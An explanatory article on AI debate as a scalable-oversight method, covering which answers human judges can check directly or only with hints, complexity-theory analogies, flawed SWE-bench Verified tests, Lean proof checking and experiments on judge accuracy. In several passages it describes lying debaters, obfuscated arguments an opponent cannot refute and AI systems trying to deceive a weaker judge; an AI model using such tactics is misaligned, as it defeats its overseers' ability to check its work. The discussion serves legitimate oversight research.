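# Which Problems Human Judges Can Check Directly, and Which They Can Check Only with Hints, in AI Debate

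## What it means to check an answer directly or with a hint

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge. The judge is a person, or in many experiments a weaker AI model standing in for one. She names a winner, and training rewards each debater for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set the idea out while all three worked at OpenAI. It is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working as AI systems overtake their supervisors. (Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two others, and they too use AI help to stretch what a person can judge.)

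Developers train AI systems partly on human verdicts about which outputs are good. These verdicts are of little use if the people giving them can't tell a sound answer from a plausible wrong one. So it matters a lot which answers people can check directly, and what hints they would need to check the others.

### Alaska, Bali and a missing passport

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where the judge should go on vacation. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", meaning that no other place would suit the judge better. The judge can hardly check this claim because she has no other place to compare with Alaska. Alice's opponent, Bob, then answers "Bali". Choosing between two places is much easier than searching the whole world, and Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob.

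Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge hadn't thought of this, but she can easily confirm it because she knows whether she has a passport and when she wants to leave. This puts Alaska ahead. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which she can look up, and Bali is ahead again.

After hearing "Bali" the judge felt ready to decide, and after the passport remark she felt ready to decide the other way. Both times she hadn't heard a relevant fact. The debate therefore ends only when one debater believes that no further remark would change her mind and resigns, even if she felt sure earlier. In the version retold in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), the debater for Alaska has no reply to the expedited service, so Bali wins.

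The judge could understand the whole exchange and confirm each remark once she heard it, but she wouldn't have known to look for it.

In a *direct check*, the judge decides from the question and the submitted answer alone, within the time she has. A *hint* is any extra material that makes a check feasible for her. The papers mostly call it a witness, critique, counterargument or sub-claim, depending on its role. A *hinted check* is one she can carry out only after receiving a hint, and she must be able to confirm for herself how the hint bears on the answer. The passport remark meets this last condition. The claim "Seasoned travellers all prefer Alaska" might well persuade her, but it gives her nothing to confirm. For some questions, no hint would help. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is hopeless if both debaters saw it land and the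 judge never will.

### From doing a task to arguing about its flaws

The 2018 paper arranges tasks by how much help a person needs to supervise them. The lowest level contains tasks she can do herself, such as naming what is in a picture or using a robotic gripper to pick up a block. An AI system can learn those by imitation. The next level contains tasks she cannot do but can judge on sight. For example, few people could work out the commands that make a robot do a backflip, but almost anybody can see whether it did one. At the level above that, an answer's flaw is too subtle for her to spot unless someone points it out. At the highest level, the flaws themselves are open to dispute. The passport objection to Bali had a flaw, and the expedited service might have had one too, such as its price. If the objections to objections continue until the judge has enough to decide, the result is a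 debate.

Irving and colleagues tie this ladder to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a procedure H that reads a statement and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

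Suppose first that the judge has only the question q, and computes H(q). The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that a fast procedure can settle from q alone. P corresponds to the tasks a person can do herself.

Suppose an AI system also gives the judge a hint, x. The answer to the question is "yes" if H(q, x) is true for some x. Questions of this form make up the class NP, in which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast procedure can check, even if the proof was hard to find. This class contains the tasks she can judge but not do. Whether NP contains anything outside P is an open problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the belief that it does as a famous conjecture, and the whole ladder is based on the assumption that it is true.

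With an opponent added, Alice picks x to make the judge say yes, then Bob sees x and picks y to make the judge say no. The answer is "yes" if there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) is true. These questions form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂P. The first two moves of the holiday debate fit this formula, where x is Alice's destination, y is Bob's rival destination, and H is the judge's verdict that x is at least as good as y. If the judge can reliably rank any two places, two moves are enough to find the best one, because if Alice picks anything worse, Bob can name a better place.

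In another example, from engineering, Alice submits a simplified circuit and claims that it behaves like the original on every input. With 64 input wires there are more than eighteen quintillion inputs, so the judge can't try them all. Bob names one input y on which he says the two circuits disagree, and the judge runs both on it. If the outputs differ, Alice's claim is false. If Bob doesn't name such an input, that alone doesn't prove her claim, and it is evidence for it only to the extent that he is able and willing to find one.

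Each further turn lets the debate reach one more level. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question (again, no faster than a fixed power), the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is an example. Irving and colleagues conclude that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial-time work could supervise answers to any question in PSPACE. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a limited verifier back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines.

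Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only", and they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The results also assume a judge, H, who never gets tired and never errs, unlike a real person. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned, and that no physical computer is likely to solve worst-case NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE ones. That is a good reason not to read the complexity classes literally. It weakens the ladder less, because the ladder sorts problems by what the judge needs from someone else, which may just as easily be a fact as the result of a calculation.

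### The same fact, submitted two ways

Whether a judge can check an answer directly depends on what the answer includes. If the answer is "8,051 = 83 × 97", she can check it directly by multiplying. If the answer is only "8,051 is composite", meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, she has nothing to multiply. Working by hand, she would try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and 83 is the twenty-third prime she would reach. For this claim, the factor 83 is a hint. It is the strongest sort of hint, a *witness*, which proves the claim once she has checked it.

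The arithmetic is the same in both cases. In the formula for NP, x is part of the answer in one case and has to be supplied separately in the other. Lechner and colleagues make the same distinction with satisfiability, the problem of whether some setting of a formula's variables to true or false makes the formula true. If the answer is only "yes", the judge has nothing to check, but if the setting comes with it, she can plug in the values and see whether the formula is true.

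Whether a judge can check an answer directly also depends on her tools and skill. With a computer, she can check "8,051 is composite" directly, because fast procedures can test whether a number is prime, even when it is far too large to factor. A strong Go player can assess a move that means nothing to a beginner.

Time will be the main constraint for reviewers of real work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes training a programming system without having a human expert carefully review each pull request (a proposed change to a shared body of code). One debater writes the change and a second reviews it for flaws. An expert with a free day might well find the same flaws herself, but with only ten minutes she needs someone to point to the faulty line. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for every problem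 debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds a roughly fixed amount of reading. The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so it isn't a reliable guide to how long a real review will take.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes a judge who lacks decisive evidence from one who can already see the task and the candidate answer, such as a piece of code. The second judge needs to know where to look, rather than the information the first is missing.

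### Why one line of argument can be enough

In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is zero-sum. After training, the system can give its answer without a debate.

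Two conventions of debate would seem odd in ordinary conversation. A debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several. Also, a debater who changes course loses. If Alice had responded to "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

These conventions reduce what the judge has to read by keeping the debate on a single line. The reason an answer is right is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, which is far too large to show anyone. If each debater had three possible remarks at every turn, a debate of six turns could go 729 different ways, and the judge would read only one of them.

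Irving and colleagues use Go to explain why one path might be enough. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, proposes a move, and nobody much weaker than AlphaZero can tell whether it is good. So a second copy of AlphaZero plays a countermove, the first copy answers, and they continue to the end of the game. A novice can then count the score. The result gives her evidence about the proposed move even if she doesn't understand it, because the opponent was trying to win and was strong enough to exploit a bad move. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game between two professionals can reasonably guess which is the better player.

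If Alice's answer is right and she argues well, she can reply to every objection. Bob wants to win, so he picks the objection most likely to defeat her. If it fails, his weaker objections would presumably have failed too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes another branch of the holiday debate, in which the opponent objects that Bali is too hot, but the judge prefers too hot to too cold. The opponent then says that Alaska is pleasant in summer, but it is January. Bali wins in this branch too. A judge who had read only the passport exchange could have guessed this if she trusted the debater for Alaska to choose the strongest objection.

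When two beginners play, the result is almost no evidence of whether the opening move was good. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI to find out which rules favour honesty, made the same point about debate in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP. She said that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent actually raised the relevant criticisms.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

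Debate needs more than competent opponents, because a competent debater could also be a competent liar. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, so it is best to treat the claim as a hypothesis.

One reason to believe this is that a lie about one detail tends to require more lies about the details around it. OpenAI researchers informally played a game in which two people could see a photograph and argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. The judge saw only the pixels they revealed, at most one each. Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't concede this, so he says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. But a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of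 the rectangle, where there is no green, so Bob must invent something else. This goes on until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. The honest player usually won, but this is weak evidence because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and an AI system might not.

The paper's one formal experiment used a small image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the work, explains that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. But the liar in this game could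 only select real pixels. In an ordinary argument a debater can make up nearly anything, and the judge's protection is her ability to check the claims.

Debate therefore depends heavily on the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may never change the judge's mind. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may make judges better if they are above some threshold of ability and worse if they are below it, though the paper presents this as intuition and notes that nobody knows which side of the threshold people fall on. Lechner and colleagues give a mathematical reason to worry about occasional judging errors. They construct learning problems on which debaters can limit themselves to d mistakes if every verdict is sound, but must make on the order of d times k mistakes if k verdicts are corrupted. The debaters can cause problems too. Li and colleagues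 recount how theorists encountered obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest arguments that an equally able opponent cannot efficiently refute.

The most recent evidence from people is mildly encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that human judges choosing between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy after reading a debate. The judges did not improve when an adviser argued unopposed for one answer. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed.

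## Deciding whether a person can check the answer unaided

Suppose an AI system designs a steel bracket and reports that the bracket holds 200 kilograms and weighs less than one kilogram. Whether an engineer can check this by herself depends on the answers to five questions. She should ask them in order, because the later ones are hard to answer until the earlier ones have been answered.

1. Is there a written standard of success? Here there is, in the form of two figures. If she had asked for "a good bracket", two engineers could disagree about the same bracket without either making a mistake.
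2. Does the standard cover everything that matters? A bracket can meet both figures and rust through within a year. It helps to imagine an answer that meets the standard to the letter and that she would still regret accepting. Each one she can think of is a gap in the standard.
3. Can she see all the relevant evidence? With the bracket on her bench, she can hang a weight from it. With only a drawing and the supplier's word about the steel, she can check the drawing.
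4. Does the claim say that something exists, or that nothing does? "There is a bracket under one kilogram that holds 200" is true if this bracket does it. "No lighter bracket would hold 200" is a claim about every bracket anyone could make.
5. Does a full check fit the time she has? Hanging a weight takes minutes. Finding out whether the bracket survives ten years of vibration takes longer, and testing it for an afternoon is a check of a different claim.

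A judge can check the answer directly if the standard is written and complete, the evidence is in front of her, one example is enough, and she has the time. If the standard is missing or has gaps, no hint about the bracket will help until somebody writes or completes the standard. If one of the other conditions isn't met, a hint may help.

### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

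One example is enough to prove that something exists. To confirm that there is a prime number between 90 and 100, the judge only needs to be shown 97. One example can also refute a claim that something doesn't exist, but failing to find an example proves the claim only if the search covered every possibility. The judge can confirm that there is no prime between 24 and 28 by checking 25, 26 and 27. She can't check every possible input to Alice's simplified circuit because there are far too many.

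Many claims of absence aren't worded as such. "The program is correct" means that no input makes it misbehave, "the plan is safe" means that no likely circumstances lead to disaster, and "this problem is unsolved" means that nobody has solved it. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Weil had relied on a website that listed them as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. Anyone could then confirm that those papers existed, but Bloom's list could not have established that there were none.

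The more often a judge catches flaws, the more likely an answer is to be sound when she finds none. Suppose half of all answers of some kind are flawed, and she never rejects a sound one. If she catches 90% of the flawed answers, the chance that an answer she has passed is flawed falls from 50% to about 9%. If she catches 40%, it falls only to 37.5%. She won't know how often she catches flaws until someone measures it.

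### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for human supervision of AI comes from the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on AI-assisted supervision, the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls this a "really general principle". His examples include the belief that NP is larger than P, sports spectators who can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers who can tell which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He allows some exceptions from cryptography (encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption), but he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

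The sport and smartphone examples are direct checks, and they work because the standard is unusually simple. The scoreboard shows who won, and the shopper is the authority on which phone she prefers, though not on whether it leaks her data. Leike's main example is a hinted check. He says that people are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but can confirm a bug much more easily if someone names an input and the line where the code goes wrong.

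John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from thinking about problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition. If so, the principle is only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample is halting. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks everyday experience misleads people in the same way, because they mostly delegate work they can check. He says reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake.

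Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate paper, replied with an example. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can simply make it twelve inches tall. A judge given a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need a very precise instrument, and perhaps a more exact definition of "tall", to check it, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a judge who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

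Wentworth answered that this doesn't work against an adversary. Someone who wants to fool the judge will look for a program that seems obviously to halt but doesn't, and she won't know to send it back. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but he expected that someone else could then point out the trick and that she would see it. He said it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem but quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that stays hard to confirm even after someone points it out. Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as computer security, where a person who claims to have found a hole in a system can prove it by breaking in. He had also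 looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose contestants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

Wentworth's argument shows that answers are not always easy to check, so a reviewer has to determine whether checking is easy for the particular problem. It doesn't show that ordinary work resembles the halting problem. His example unfairly compares writing one program of the programmer's choice with judging every possible program. Checking can also be hard partly because the maker withholds information, as when she submits 8,051 without its factors.

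Christiano's reply shows that a judge who can refuse unclear work may avoid a lot of hard checking. However, she will also refuse some sound work, and she must be able to tell when work is unclear. When a clever adversary prevents her from telling, Christiano's argument depends on someone else showing her the trick.

The three hold closer views on unaided checking than their argument suggests. Leike and Christiano both say that people find it hard to spot flaws in code by themselves, and none of the three gives a reason to think that a person can certify a large piece of work as free of flaws without help. They disagree about how often a hint would be enough.

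### Tests that failed correct programs

Software seems well suited to direct checks, since anyone can run a program against a set of tests and read the result. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests AI systems this way on 500 programming problems, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 public Python projects. The AI system gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and writes a change. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken. The change counts as correct only if it passes every test.

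OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these 138 problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, or related faults in the problem description.

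In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a problem in pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the problem description. A programmer who solves the problem but gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the problem description. One problem in the algebra package SymPy describes a single missing root, but its tests cover three separate issues. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

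The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, about 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model kept failing them, so the rate among the other 362 is probably lower.

Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove faults like these, when OpenAI picked the 500 from a pool of 1,699. But to approve a set of tests, a reviewer must be satisfied that it rejects no correct solution, which is a claim of absence covering every way a programmer might write the fix. The 2026 audit had more reviewers per problem, and it also started with a hint about where to look, because o3 kept failing on certain problems.

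Passing the tests could mislead too. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Relying on memory in this way may not bother a judge who only wants to know whether the change works, but it matters a lot to one comparing the skill of two AI systems, so the two judges need different standards for the same test results.

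A reviewer who relies on tests can therefore check whether they require anything the request doesn't, and whether they leave any part of the request untested.

### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians have a stricter tool in Lean, a programming language in which they can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A long proof is valid only if none of its steps fails, and a tired reader can easily overlook one that does. Lean checks every step and accepts the proof only if each one follows from the axioms, the definitions and what came before. An author can mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry", so readers also count these placeholders. Quartz (2026) reports that ten proofs OpenAI published in August 2026 contained none.

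Lean certifies that the proof establishes the theorem as someone typed it in. A person must still confirm that the typed statement matches the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture, which is unproved, claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. A formal version states that for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out the words "larger than n", a single pair, such as 3 and 5, is enough to prove the statement. Lean would correctly accept that proof, but the conjecture would remain unproved.

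A judge who receives a Lean proof can skip the proof, but she must read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is far less work, but she still needs to know both the mathematics and Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, faced this difficulty when it assembled 68 unsolved problems for AI systems to attempt in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already written formal statements for 50 of them, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed a first review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff aren't Lean experts and that errors may remain.

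On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them largely the work of an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the results were at different stages of verification and some without a Lean version could contain errors. The company promised to fix errors quickly and produce more Lean versions.

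A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs, correcting some claims and clarifying some assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's account that it found the problems in an internal audit.

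A judge has to read the proof of any result without a Lean version, and the obstacle is time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and just one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming to go through even the list of abstracts, which is about 40 pages long. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries about the results that lack a Lean version, which are more than half of the total.

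OpenAI had been more careful in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped to formalise all ten proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness, whereas OpenAI called the October manuscripts raw research data. A reviewer should treat the two releases differently. For both, she needs evidence from outside Lean to judge whether a result is new or worth having.

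### A pilot to measure what the judge misses

Even a judge who has the standard, the evidence and the time may overlook a lot. Giving her answers with known errors shows which errors she catches. Leike recommends starting with real answers to real requests and putting a flaw into some of them. The judge sees only one version of an answer, and has to say whether it is the original or the flawed one or, better, find the flaw. In his full design, a second group of judges does the same task with AI help, and the group without help serves as the baseline.

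The judge should work with the tools and time limit she will have in the real job. An audience member at Leike's talk suggested that planted flaws may leave traces in the wording. The judge could then learn to recognise tampering instead of error. Leike agreed that removing such traces could be quite difficult. One remedy is to include mistakes that AI systems made by themselves, and another is to make harmless edits to the sound answers too.

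Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five collections of answers with known errors, and their methods are worth copying. For the medical collection, they took 319 exam questions and an AI model's answers, most of which were wrong. Two clinicians assessed each answer without seeing the official key, typically spending about half an hour on it. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 questions on which neither clinician agreed with the key, because the right answer was then uncertain. For a collection of graduate-level science problems, they asked experts, most of whom had PhDs, to revise AI-written wrong solutions until they could fool a non-expert with a search engine and a calculator. Each solution had to have one clear first error. For the programming collection, they ran the benchmark's test cases to confirm that each planted bug broke the program.

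Recchia and colleagues also tested how well experts could tell sound material from flawed. An expert can accept something flawed (a missed error) or reject something sound (a false alarm). The rates below follow from the study's figures.

| What the experts judged | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions, one clinician per answer | 55.6% | 8.1% |
| Python programs | 2.2% | 0.9% |
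| Sentences in legal arguments, one expert | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Sentences in arguments about surgery, majority of three clinicians | 10.3% | 8.5% |

The programmers did extremely well, but the clinicians in the baseline accepted 89 of 160 flawed answers. The clinicians' overall accuracy was 57.7%, whereas a judge who rejected every answer unread would have scored 72%, the share of answers that were flawed. The sentence results probably overstate the experts' accuracy a little, because Recchia and colleagues left out sentences on which their original reviewers disagreed.

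A single accuracy figure can also hide which kind of error a judge makes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024, judged 66.7% of the medical answers and 66.8% of the science solutions correctly. In medicine it missed 44% of the flawed answers and rejected only 6% of the sound ones, while in science it missed 4% of the flawed solutions and rejected 62% of the sound ones. It therefore needs help finding errors in medicine and recognising good work in science, where showing it more objections might make it worse. Anyone who uses a weaker AI model in place of a human judge should measure both error rates in each field.

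The two rates also carry over from the pilot to real work, where flawed answers may be much rarer. In the pilot, 61% of the medical answers that the clinicians passed were flawed. If only 5% of incoming answers were flawed and both rates stayed the same, about 3% of the answers they passed would be flawed, so their review would have lowered the share of flawed answers only from 5% to 3%.

A judge may reject a flawed answer for a bad reason, so she should also say where the error is. In the medical collection, the expert's account of the error matched the reference account in only 34.4% of the cases compared. The rate was lower, at 26.4%, for arguments that reached the right verdict about a program but explained it wrongly. Some of the mismatches arise because experts can describe the same fault in different ways.

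What judges are told about the model's accuracy can also affect their judgments. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the AI model had got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69.1% to 57.6%, while the other clinicians' rates hardly changed. A pilot should therefore tell judges no more about the error rate than they will know in the real job.

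A small pilot can't show that a judge is very reliable. If she catches all 30 planted errors, her true rate of missed errors could still be nearly 10%. The planted errors may also be easier to catch than the ones that matter most, and Recchia and colleagues warn that their own planted errors may differ from those of an AI system trying to deceive. Reviewers can make up for some of this by adding every error they miss in real work to the next pilot.

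## Choosing a hint the judge can check

When a judge can't check an answer directly, she will do better to ask for a hint she can test, such as an input that makes the program fail or the page that supports a figure. If she only asks "Is this right?", she gets another opinion to weigh. The kind of hint she needs depends on what the answer claims, because each kind proves only one thing.

### Two claims that a little arithmetic settles

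A judge can check that 2⁶⁷ − 1 (147,573,952,589,676,412,927) is composite by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but she will try more than ten million primes before one divides it evenly. If somebody gives her the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287, she needs only one long multiplication. If the product matches, the number is composite, no matter who found the factors or whether that person wanted to mislead her.

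So a witness is the best hint to ask for when one exists, but it proves only the claim it belongs to. Multiplying the two factors doesn't show that they are prime, which would matter if the claim had been that the number has exactly two prime factors. And if a debater failed to produce any factors, that wouldn't show that the number is prime.

Claims that something does not exist are harder to check, but some also have short proofs. Suppose a factory earns 3 for each tonne of product x and 2 for each tonne of product y. It can make at most 4 tonnes in total and at most 3 tonnes of x. In symbols, the problem is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0. An AI system answers that the factory can earn at most 11, by making 3 tonnes of x and 1 tonne of y.

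The judge can confirm that this plan respects the limits and earns 9 + 2 = 11. That shows the factory can earn 11, but there are infinitely many other plans (the amounts needn't be whole tonnes), and one of them might earn more. She can't try them all. Now someone gives her the hint "twice the first limit plus the second", and she writes it out:

- Twice the first limit: 2x + 2y ≤ 8
- The second limit: x ≤ 3
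- The sum of the two: 3x + 2y ≤ 11

Every permitted plan respects both limits, so it also respects their sum. The left side of that sum is what the factory earns, so the hint shows that no permitted plan can earn more than 11. The proposed plan earns 11, so it is optimal.

A weaker hint would have been "multiply the first limit by three". This gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and because y is never negative, 3x + 2y can't exceed 12 either. The judge would then know that the submitted plan is within 1 of the best, but not that it is the best. She should also check that the hint doesn't multiply any limit by a negative number, which would turn "at most" into "at least".

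These problems are linear programs, and the strong duality theorem guarantees that whenever a best plan exists, some combination of the limits proves that it is best. The guarantee no longer holds when the amounts must be whole numbers. If crates weigh 2 tonnes each and a lorry carries 3, the weight limit alone gives "at most 1.5 crates", although the lorry can take only one. Here the judge can round down, but in larger problems the rounded bound may still be above the true maximum. Still, a judge who faces a claim that something does not exist should ask whether anyone can supply a bound like this before she settles for a search.

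### Cases that break a claim

Most claims about programs, plans and designs have no such bound, and the judge has to rely on attempts to refute them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens only files inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get round this check by giving another directory a similar name.

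The judge can turn this objection into a counterexample by running the function on `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which starts with the right characters but lies outside the directory. If the file opens, the code is wrong, however many other paths it handles correctly.

To accept a counterexample, a judge must check that the answer gets the case wrong and that the claim covers the case. The second check is easy to forget. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of program changes. Most of their false alarms concerned behaviour that the official fix shares, and some were based on requirements beyond the original request. A judge who ran the code might well see the behaviour such a reviewer described, but would be wrong to reject the change because of it.

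Even a valid counterexample doesn't show how serious the fault is or how hard it would be to repair. It also doesn't show that a rival answer is right, since both debaters can be wrong.

### Evidence from a source

Many answers depend on what a document contains, and the natural hint is a quotation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for court staff in Los Angeles who review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. A language model picks out passages that bear on a legal requirement. The software then searches for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find, which removes invented quotations. After this check, the model recommends whether to treat the requirement as satisfied.

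In one example, the assistant quotes page 2 of a complaint, where the debt's owner states that the last payment was on 4 December 2022. The reviewer can open the page and see the sentence, which proves that the complaint gives the date. The law also requires evidence for the date in a sworn declaration, and she needs a different quotation to check that.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave quotations to people checking facts and warned them that a genuine quotation might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A judge can usually tell whether a passage is relevant by reading it, but it is much harder to tell whether it is sufficient, because that depends on what the person who chose it left out.

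### How true pixels can support a false digit

The 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which debaters showed pixels to an image classifier, is a useful study of selective evidence because the debaters couldn't fake the pixels. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels with ink in them, then froze it so that it couldn't learn from the debates. Further training would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is meant for cases where nobody knows them.

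After the honest debater and the liar named their digits and showed their pixels, the judge scored every digit, and the debater whose digit scored higher won. The rules favored the liar, because Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits on each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any of them won.

In another version of the experiment, without precommitment, the liar named no digit and won if the judge's top guess was any wrong digit.

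| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The figures are the share of images on which the judge got the digit right or the honest debater won. With four pixels, adding precommitment raised this share by more than twice as much as debate without precommitment had raised it over random pixels. A liar who has claimed "8" can't switch to "3" when the honest player's pixels start to rule out 8. But precommitment also makes the judge's task easier, since the judge compares two digits instead of ten, so better-chosen pixels don't account for the whole improvement over random ones.

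Most of the lies that still worked were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Much of a 5's ink is where an 8 would also have ink, so the liar could reveal pixels that fit both. The best evidence that the digit isn't an 8 is the blank space where the rest of the 8 should be. Irving and colleagues suspect these lies worked because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. The judge had also learned from random pixels, and had no way to account for a liar choosing some of the pixels it saw in a debate.

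A written source can mislead in the same way. A supplier can truthfully quote three successful tests of a pump and leave out a fourth that failed. The judge needs someone who wants to find the fourth test, and rules that let that person show her what the source omits as well as what it includes.

### The place where an argument goes wrong

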